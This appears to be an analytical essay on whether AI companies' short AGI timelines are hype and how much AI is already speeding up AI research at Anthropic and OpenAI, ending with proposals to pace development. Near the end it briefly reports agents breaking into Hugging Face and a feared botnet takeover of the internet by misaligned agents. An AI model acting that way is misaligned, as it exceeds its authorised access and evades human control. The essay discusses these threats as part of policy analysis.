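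Vague claims are more suspicious, because they bring publicity without the risk of being wrong. Shultz's example is Jensen Huang, who wrote again in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies trying to build AGI, and his claim can't be checked. Anthropic's official forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can be, because it lists specific abilities and a date, and it will embarrass the company if it is wrong.

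Critics who say that short timelines help AI companies attract staff and customers usually make the point as a remark about branding. Quartz, for example, said that one of Amodei's essays also read as a positioning statement. An engineer who believes AGI is two years away has a reason to join an AI company now instead of finishing a doctorate, and a business with the same belief has a reason to sign a contract early. Amodei is open about part of this. He writes that Anthropic wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", and if companies compete on safety, a reputation for worrying about AI is commercially useful.

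Shultz also gives an example of distraction. In early September 2026, The Intercept reported on the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, and The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Shultz thinks the Navier–Stokes proof drew attention away from both stories, as did a viral thread in which Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence. Since Coxon was attacking the companies, they hardly planned this distraction, but it does suggest that talk of superintelligence can crowd out other stories without anyone intending it.

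Short timelines also make a race with China look more urgent. A six-month lead could be decisive if AGI is two years away, but means little if it is 20 years away. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would keep going. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with him about restricting chip exports but objects to the adversarial framing, and thinks the essay essentially affirms a commitment to racing. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* uses Amodei's own warning against him, arguing that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is "suicidally reckless". This objection doesn't dispute the timeline, and it gets stronger if the timeline is right, because there would be less time to arrange cooperation.

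### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

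Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Clark had just shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

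They did disagree about state laws. Anthropic had repeatedly opposed an administration-backed proposal to block state regulation of AI for ten years. It was also the only major AI company to support SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading AI developers, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

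Regulation can favour large companies because much of its cost is fixed. A rule that costs $50 million a year to follow would take 5% of revenue from a company earning $1 billion, but less than 0.1% from one earning $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's annualised revenue in September 2026. SB 53 is a poor example because its transparency rules apply to leading developers, not the startups Sacks said he was defending.

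Karpf's version of the charge fits the facts better. He says Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but only of kinds that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring its rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also doubts that outside evaluators working inside AI companies would stay independent without government backing, and compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He would prefer regulators to use their existing powers to hold companies liable for harm. These criticisms could hold even if Amodei is right about the danger, because a company can sincerely want a rule that also benefits it.

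Nearly everyone in the 2025 quarrel had something to gain. Sacks was a venture capitalist. Musk, who endorsed Sacks's side, ran a competing AI company. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", was a partner at a firm that had invested in it. Sacks also argued that a patchwork of state laws could make the United States lose its lead in the race with China. Anyone who rejects Anthropic's claims because of its interests would have to reject most of the replies as well.

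The charges of hype and regulatory capture also predict different behaviour. A company that only wanted to impress investors would do best to say that AGI is near and will be safe. A company that wanted favourable rules would emphasise danger, but it could do that by warning about cyberattacks by current models, without mentioning AGI. Regulatory capture therefore explains the warnings better than hype does, but it does little to explain why the predicted dates are so early.

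Warning people about AI can also hurt the companies that do it. A lawyer suing an AI company can quote its leaders on how dangerous AI is, and a legislator can use the same words to justify rules the company dislikes. Amodei writes that Anthropic has kept arguing for regulation even though people accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. That is some evidence of sincerity, but not much if the company expects to gain more from the rules it wants than it loses from the criticism.

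### Exaggeration and sincere belief

People who call the timelines hype may mean that company leaders are lying, or that the leaders sincerely believe the timelines because of where they work and what they stand to gain. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says he can't assume the same of Altman or Musk. He thinks good intentions are easily warped in predictable ways.

Hiring can leave an AI company staffed largely by people who think AGI is near, without anyone lying. Suppose that 1,000 of a field's 10,000 engineers believe this. Half of these believers apply to the company, and so do 5% of everyone else. The company gets 500 applications from believers and 450 from others, so believers are 10% of the field but 53% of the applicants. This would happen whether or not AGI was near. Once hired, believers work with colleagues who agree with them, and those who come to doubt the mission have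 more reason to leave.

Lying and sincere bias should produce different evidence. If leaders are lying, their private forecasts should be later than their public ones, employees who leave should report the difference, and the company should make more cautious claims in documents where false statements carry legal penalties. If leaders are sincere but biased, their private and public forecasts should match, and both should tend to be too early.

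The people who have left so far seem more sincere than self-serving. Coxon left Anthropic more alarmed about superintelligence than its leaders sounded. Another Anthropic researcher, who stayed, agreed publicly that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10% within a decade, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Shultz is unimpressed by Coxon, who seems to have worked at Anthropic for only a few months and gave few details of what he saw there. His short time there and lack of detail are good reasons not to treat him as an expert witness on Anthropic, but they do not suggest that he was repeating a sales pitch.

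The company leaders' record also fits a mild bias better than it fits the idea that they made up their timelines. Todd found that their forecasts were mostly a little early over the 18 months he checked, while those of superforecasters and the public were too late.

Many people find it suspicious that the companies warn about AI while building it. CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* described the company as "barreling ahead" with its share offering despite concerns about AI going rogue. But someone who believes that others will build AI anyway, and less carefully, could sincerely warn about it and still build it. This behaviour fits both greed and Amodei's stated reasoning, so it is weak evidence for one over the other.

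Forecasters with nothing to sell are a better check on the companies' timelines. Williams notes that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, describing AI up to 2026, has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. They also want AI companies to slow down, so their forecast is unlikely to be a sales pitch. But they have reputations to protect, since AI 2027 made them famous for short timelines.

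Most people with no financial stake in AI do not accept the short timelines. The expert panel described earlier gave a median date of 2050 for a demanding kind of AGI, assuming it comes this century. Some disinterested people do accept them, so the short timelines are not just something the companies made up. But a person's lack of a financial stake does not show which date is right.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

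In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees, from every department, and the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences between the two groups' expectations for the future. The averages in the third row come from Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

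| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their working time they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% among workers |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

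Anthropic's staff use the company's models every day, so they would be hard to fool if its leaders were knowingly exaggerating. In an internal poll, the staff also expected very fast progress. This is good evidence that the leaders are not simply lying, but it is not conclusive, because the company chose to publish the poll, and employees of a company about to sell shares usually gain if the price is high.

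The poll is weaker support for the leaders' actual dates. A Nobel-level discovery in 2030 would come three years after Anthropic's official forecast for AI with the intellect of a Nobel laureate. Amodei thought AI might overtake people at everything by early 2028. An employee who was confident of that would expect AI to be able to do nearly all of their work by 2030, but the average answer was 75%. Many of the staff seem to expect somewhat slower progress than their chief executive's faster scenario, though some may think that part of their job needs a human, whatever AI can do.

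Sacher and colleagues looked for the source of the gap between staff and the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, and in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. Park reports that the researchers therefore attributed the gap to different experience of AI rather than different theories about the labour market.

Selection could produce the same gap, because Anthropic polled people who had already chosen to work there. Polling people before they join and again a year later would help separate the two explanations. If experience matters, their expectations should rise after they arrive.

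When Morning Consult repeated the questions in late September, the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. The Navier–Stokes proof had come out earlier that month and may have contributed. The original 39% also leaves out people who answered "don't know", which 12–21% of the public chose, depending on the question. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

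### What Anthropic told investors

Misleading people in a share prospectus is riskier than misleading them on a podcast, because investors can sue over false statements. Anthropic's prospectus, which became public in late October 2026, devotes 90 pages to risks and says the company's products could pose an "existential risk to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

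Mowshowitz, who read the text closely, thought it played down the danger. By his account, it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, because Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Yet the core of the business plan was recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop". The company told investors that without such self-improvement it would lose to its rivals.

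Anthropic's emphasis evidently depends on its audience. The prospectus presents the loop as something the business needs, while Amodei's essay from the month before warned that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and called for slower progress. Both can be true, but someone who read only one would be misled about how the company sees its situation. This supports critics who say commercial interests shape what Anthropic tells people, especially about danger. It gives less support to those who say Anthropic invents short timelines, because both texts treat the loop as real and important.

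In a filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

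Cotra thought, based on a METR report, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not work on that report. If she is right, the filing was cautious, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a company inventing progress to sell shares.

However, the legal risk should not carry too much weight. "May imminently" is a hedge that would be hard to prove false in court. Lawyers also encourage companies to list every risk they can think of, because investors can also sue over omissions. An investor who liked the business plan would probably have read this risk as good news. The filing is still better evidence than a remark on stage because it refers to a written threshold, but it concerns the speed of progress at one company and gives no date for AGI.

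### How much to discount an interested speaker

An umbrella seller's motive for forecasting rain affects how much people can learn from the forecast, but not whether it rains. If the seller forecasts rain every morning, the forecast gives listeners no information, and they should keep whatever belief they already had.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount. The odds that a claim is true, after someone asserts it, are:

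odds before × (chance of the assertion if the claim is true ÷ chance of the assertion if it is false)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within three years, which is odds of 1 to 4. A company leader who needs investors would say it was near 95% of the time if it were, and 90% of the time if it were not. The statement multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the listener's estimate rises to 21%. The table compares this with other speakers, using invented numbers:

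| Speaker and statement | Chance of the statement if AGI is near | Chance if it is not | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company seeking investors: "AGI is near" | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Expert with no stake: "AGI is near" | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Company that fears regulation: "AGI is distant" | 90% | 95% | 19% |
| Company that fears regulation: "AGI is near" | 10% | 5% | 33% |

Someone who puts the chance of AGI arriving soon at 20% would be mistaken to lower that estimate because a company seeking investors predicts short timelines. The company's statement is nearly worthless as evidence, but it isn't evidence for the opposite. Ten such statements would raise the estimate only to about 30% even if they were independent, and they are not, because the executives making them face the same incentives and talk to the same people.

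A company that fears regulation has the opposite incentive. If legislators are considering strict rules for AGI, it benefits from saying that AGI is distant or that the idea is confused, so its reassurances deserve as much skepticism as another company's hype. Most AI companies now have both motives. They want investors to expect enormous progress and governments to stay calm, so it is hard to tell which way a particular statement is biased.

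A company's financial interest is a reason to discount only the claims that a listener has to take on trust. A computer checked the Navier–Stokes proof, so OpenAI's need for money is no reason to doubt that the proof is correct.

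## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

People who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 and people who think that date is far too early agree on most benchmark scores. They disagree more about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, which is the feedback loop a fast takeoff depends on. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress at one company, forecasters can extrapolate from a process they have observed, and alignment researchers may have very little time left. If AI has increased the pace by only a tenth, the 2027 forecasts depend on a strong feedback loop when only a weak one has been observed.

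Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. It is easy to confuse with the pace of progress, which is how fast AI capabilities improve relative to an earlier period. The uplift is normally much larger than AI's effect on the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of AI progress, and that larger training runs and more data account for the rest.

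### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic had invited the evaluators to study its internal data and interview staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

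Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, the company made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result varied with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
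|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

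An index can also jump once without starting to climb faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern, with one jump at Claude Mythos and the old rate before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule it out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. Mythos models are larger than the earlier Opus models, so some of the jump may come from size instead of faster research.

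Even a lasting acceleration might have causes other than AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people had worked out how to train. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably also contributed a lot to the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less sure of the 80% figure.

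Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to write, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff had seen "signs of life". METR mostly found people doing research faster with AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

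Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover measures of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks, which a sceptic would most want to see. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. METR disclosed that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

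Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. However, METR and Anthropic were looking at the same data, and much of it is secret.

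### How fast the researchers would have to be

Cotra worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to improve algorithms to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Let *s* be the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms. Algorithms then have to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast, which is 2.5 times if *s* is two-thirds and three times if it is a half. Cotra uses a range of two to three because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

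Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour if the supply of chips stays on trend. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

That would have been enough when the acceleration began, but faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in computing power offset the loss of easy ideas. The human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to speed researchers up more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers may now need to be about ten times as fast, and says the figure could easily be much higher or lower.

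A tenfold uplift is worth much more than ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to putting every researcher in a time warp where ten days pass for each day outside.

The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate of the pace. The next table applies Cotra's first two steps to several of METR's figures, assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each case and that *s* is between a half and two-thirds:

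| Pace of progress | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.08 times | About 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 2.2–2.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 4.3–6 times |
| 2.9 times | 2.52 times | 11–16 times |

METR's published range is therefore compatible with almost any uplift that anyone has proposed, and other evidence has to narrow it down.

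### Twelve times as fast, or 1.3

Anthropic's staff gave the highest figure. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra was struck by how close the average was to the tenfold estimate.

Tadepalli had used the same polls to explain METR's findings, and then worked out what such numbers would imply. Suppose AI makes researchers only seven times as fast. If a group's output grows with the square root of its size, that speedup is equivalent to having 49 times as many researchers. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. By a similar calculation, it should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing the models. Tadepalli suspects that few people at the company would agree.

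OpenAI gave its own researchers this kind of choice. The median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. If 60% of a team can do as much with the newer AI as the whole team could with the older one, each member is working about 1.3 times as fast (√(1/0.6) ≈ 1.29). Tadepalli calculates that an uplift of this size would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

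The survey measures the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding model, so the gain over having no AI must be larger. If GPT-5.2 had made researchers 1.5 times as fast, their total speedup would be about twofold. But GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, close to when the acceleration in METR's data starts, so the survey's comparison is nearly the right one for explaining a change since then.

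Still, OpenAI's researchers were judging something they had never experienced. They may also have been reluctant to give up colleagues, regardless of the effect on output. Tadepalli suspects a bias in the other direction at Anthropic, because people who call themselves 12 times as productive would probably not say they were 1,100% more productive. Using AI, Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours that would otherwise have taken a full week, a fivefold speed-up on one task unusually well suited to AI.

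Experiment compute may explain more of the gap. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Epoch AI points out that experiments take up most of AI companies' spending on compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, and Tadepalli thinks it would be crazy for Anthropic not to. If experiment compute rose to twice its usual trend, the uplift in Cotra's second step would halve, from 4–9 times to 2–4.5 times.

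Tadepalli expects experiment compute to have mattered about as much as AI, which may overstate the role of compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, doubling experiment compute relative to trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, about a quarter of the increase needed to reach 1.9 times. For compute to have mattered as much as AI, the company must have more than doubled it relative to trend, or the acceleration must be smaller than METR's main estimate.

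Google's recovery is another reason to doubt that AI help is already decisive. Tadepalli had written off Google DeepMind on the assumption that better internal models would keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. But in November 2026 its new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks, although its figures on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI help mattered that much, a company with weaker internal models should have found it hard to catch up. However, *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that many of Google DeepMind's staff were using Anthropic's models, which would mean the company had more AI help than its own models suggest.

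### Why researchers misjudge their own speed

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason to distrust estimates like these. It randomly assigned the tasks on which open-source developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20% on average, as METR's Kwa (2026) recalls.

The developers' estimates were too high by a factor of about 1.5 (1.2/0.8). If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same factor, their 12 times becomes eight, which is still far above 1.3. So the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping, but not that Anthropic's researchers gain little from it. Nobody knows how large the error is for people who use much better models all day. Kwa thinks the developers' inexperience with AI explains part of their mistake.

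Careful surveys of AI company staff are rare. In March 2026, the median respondent to an Anthropic survey reported a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question was, how long people spent answering it, and whether Anthropic thought the result meant much. METR (2026) had similar complaints about a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report to argue that the danger from automated research was very low. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no".

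METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and found signs that they do make developers faster, but no longer trusted the design because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. For example, if ten tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI makes five of them four times as fast without speeding up the rest, the total falls from ten hours to six and a quarter. But if developers keep those five tasks out of the trial because they refuse to risk having to do them by hand, the trial will show no speed-up.

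### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's records of its code avoid some of these problems. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024, up from 2.5 times in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026.

Kwa estimated how this affects researchers' productivity. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, multiplying code output by *M* then multiplies a researcher's total output by *M*^0.5, so eight times as much code makes the researcher 2.83 times as productive. The estimate hardly changes if coding cannot substitute for thinking, and it stays between about 2.7 and 3.1 over a wide range of assumptions. This is because researchers who are held back by their other work move time away from coding, so they can have produced eight times as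 much code only if AI made coding itself far more than eight times as fast, which also frees more time for everything else.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. Kwa corrects for this and for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Kwa's central estimate, which covers only coding help, was about 2.5, and others at METR disagreed with it.

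An uplift of 2.5 in July is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. Researchers would have to be 3.5 times as fast to double that pace under Greenblatt's formula, in which research speed grows as labour to the power 0.55. Anthropic also said AI was helping more with carrying out engineering work than with research judgement.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research. He projects that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. His projection assumes that research judgement will be automated as steadily as coding was.

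### What agents manage in real work

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about what its agents do each day. It reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Even if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, adding 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday would multiply labour by 4.1. By the square-root rule, that is equivalent to making each researcher about twice as fast.

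Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot too. Fewer researchers were asking other teams for technical help, and one team had stopped holding office hours.

In November OpenAI reported that the agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Their ability is very uneven. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the part of the system that runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

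An agent that fails half the time can still save work if checking is quick. Suppose a task takes a researcher two hours by hand and ten minutes to delegate and check. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher redoes the failures by hand, each task takes the researcher 75 minutes on average, which is 1.6 times as fast. To make the researcher seven times as fast on such tasks, the agent would have to succeed about 94% of the time. OpenAI's figures therefore fit a useful but modest speedup much better than a tenfold one.

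METR's benchmarks, by contrast, suggest rapid progress. The time horizons it measured rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to three hours for GPT-5, according to Understanding AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon at 50% success was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

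Naam compared the benchmark trend with the companies' own records of real work. At 80% success, the trend gave the best models of 1 September a time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's records, which was about 12 minutes, and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which was about nine minutes.

Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. If METR's best public result is 27 hours at 50% success, the horizon at 80% should be much shorter. Some real requests are also impossible for any agent to complete. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which pushes the measured horizon down towards very short tasks. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

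But even large corrections would leave a wide gap. A model can have a time horizon of many hours on self-contained problems while researchers still have to correct it several times in an afternoon. That would explain why METR found fast progress on well-specified tasks while OpenAI's researchers valued the newest AI less than they valued half of their colleagues.

### Observations that would separate the readings

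On one reading, AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic and its researchers work several times as fast as before. On the other, AI adds 10–20%, and extra chips, new staff, one large model and the choice of benchmarks account for the rest. They lead to different expectations:

| Observation | If AI has nearly doubled the pace | If AI adds 10–20% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index over the next year | Rises by about 29 points or more | Slows towards its old rate of about 15 points |
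| Anthropic's experiment compute since late 2025 | Close to its earlier trend | Well above it |
| Staff that Anthropic's researchers would give up to keep frontier AI | Nearly all | Less than half |
| Success on real research tasks of two to four hours at Anthropic | Far above OpenAI's 46% | Similar |
| Companies with weaker internal models | Fall further behind | Keep up |

The index will take the longest to produce a result, and Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many of its benchmarks. If the loop is compounding, the slope should keep getting steeper instead of settling at twice its old value. Anthropic can check the second, third and fourth rows now. It already has the compute records, and within a week it could ask its staff OpenAI's question, having them compare frontier AI with both an older model and no AI.

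A company could also run a trial like METR's by withholding AI from randomly chosen research teams for a month, so nobody could keep the tasks best suited to AI out of the comparison. A month is too short to see any effect on finished models, but long enough to count completed experiments. Teams without AI should complete about a tenth of their usual number if AI makes researchers ten times as fast, or about three-quarters if it makes them 1.3 times as fast.

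## Whether development can be slowed to gain time

Companies and governments could change the pace of AI development, but the claim that alignment will run out of time assumes that pace is fixed. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in three and a half years, it would have to be delayed by 18 months to leave five years for alignment, or by six and a half years to leave ten.

The best-known early attempt to slow development came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The institute asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed the letter, but no leading company paused.

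By July 2026, many people inside the companies wanted at least the ability to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei signed the statement and Anthropic endorsed it.

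### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He described current models, by contrast, as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

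This argument covers only one use of the time. A pause in 2023 could also have given governments longer to develop the tools that the 1,386 employees said were missing three years later. It would also have added calendar time for research that Soares thinks extra people cannot speed up.

Two developments persuaded Amodei that AI companies now had to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

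He believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability, if researchers spent them on alignment, would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
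2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. The last would let the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

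The newest idea is a speed limit. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. AI companies have used models for routine research tasks for years, so the law needs to distinguish those uses from full self-improvement. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

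### What companies and the White House have done

Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment and other safety projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

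Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay hurts Anthropic. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers, which is harder to dismiss as part of its normal schedule. Investors were not alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

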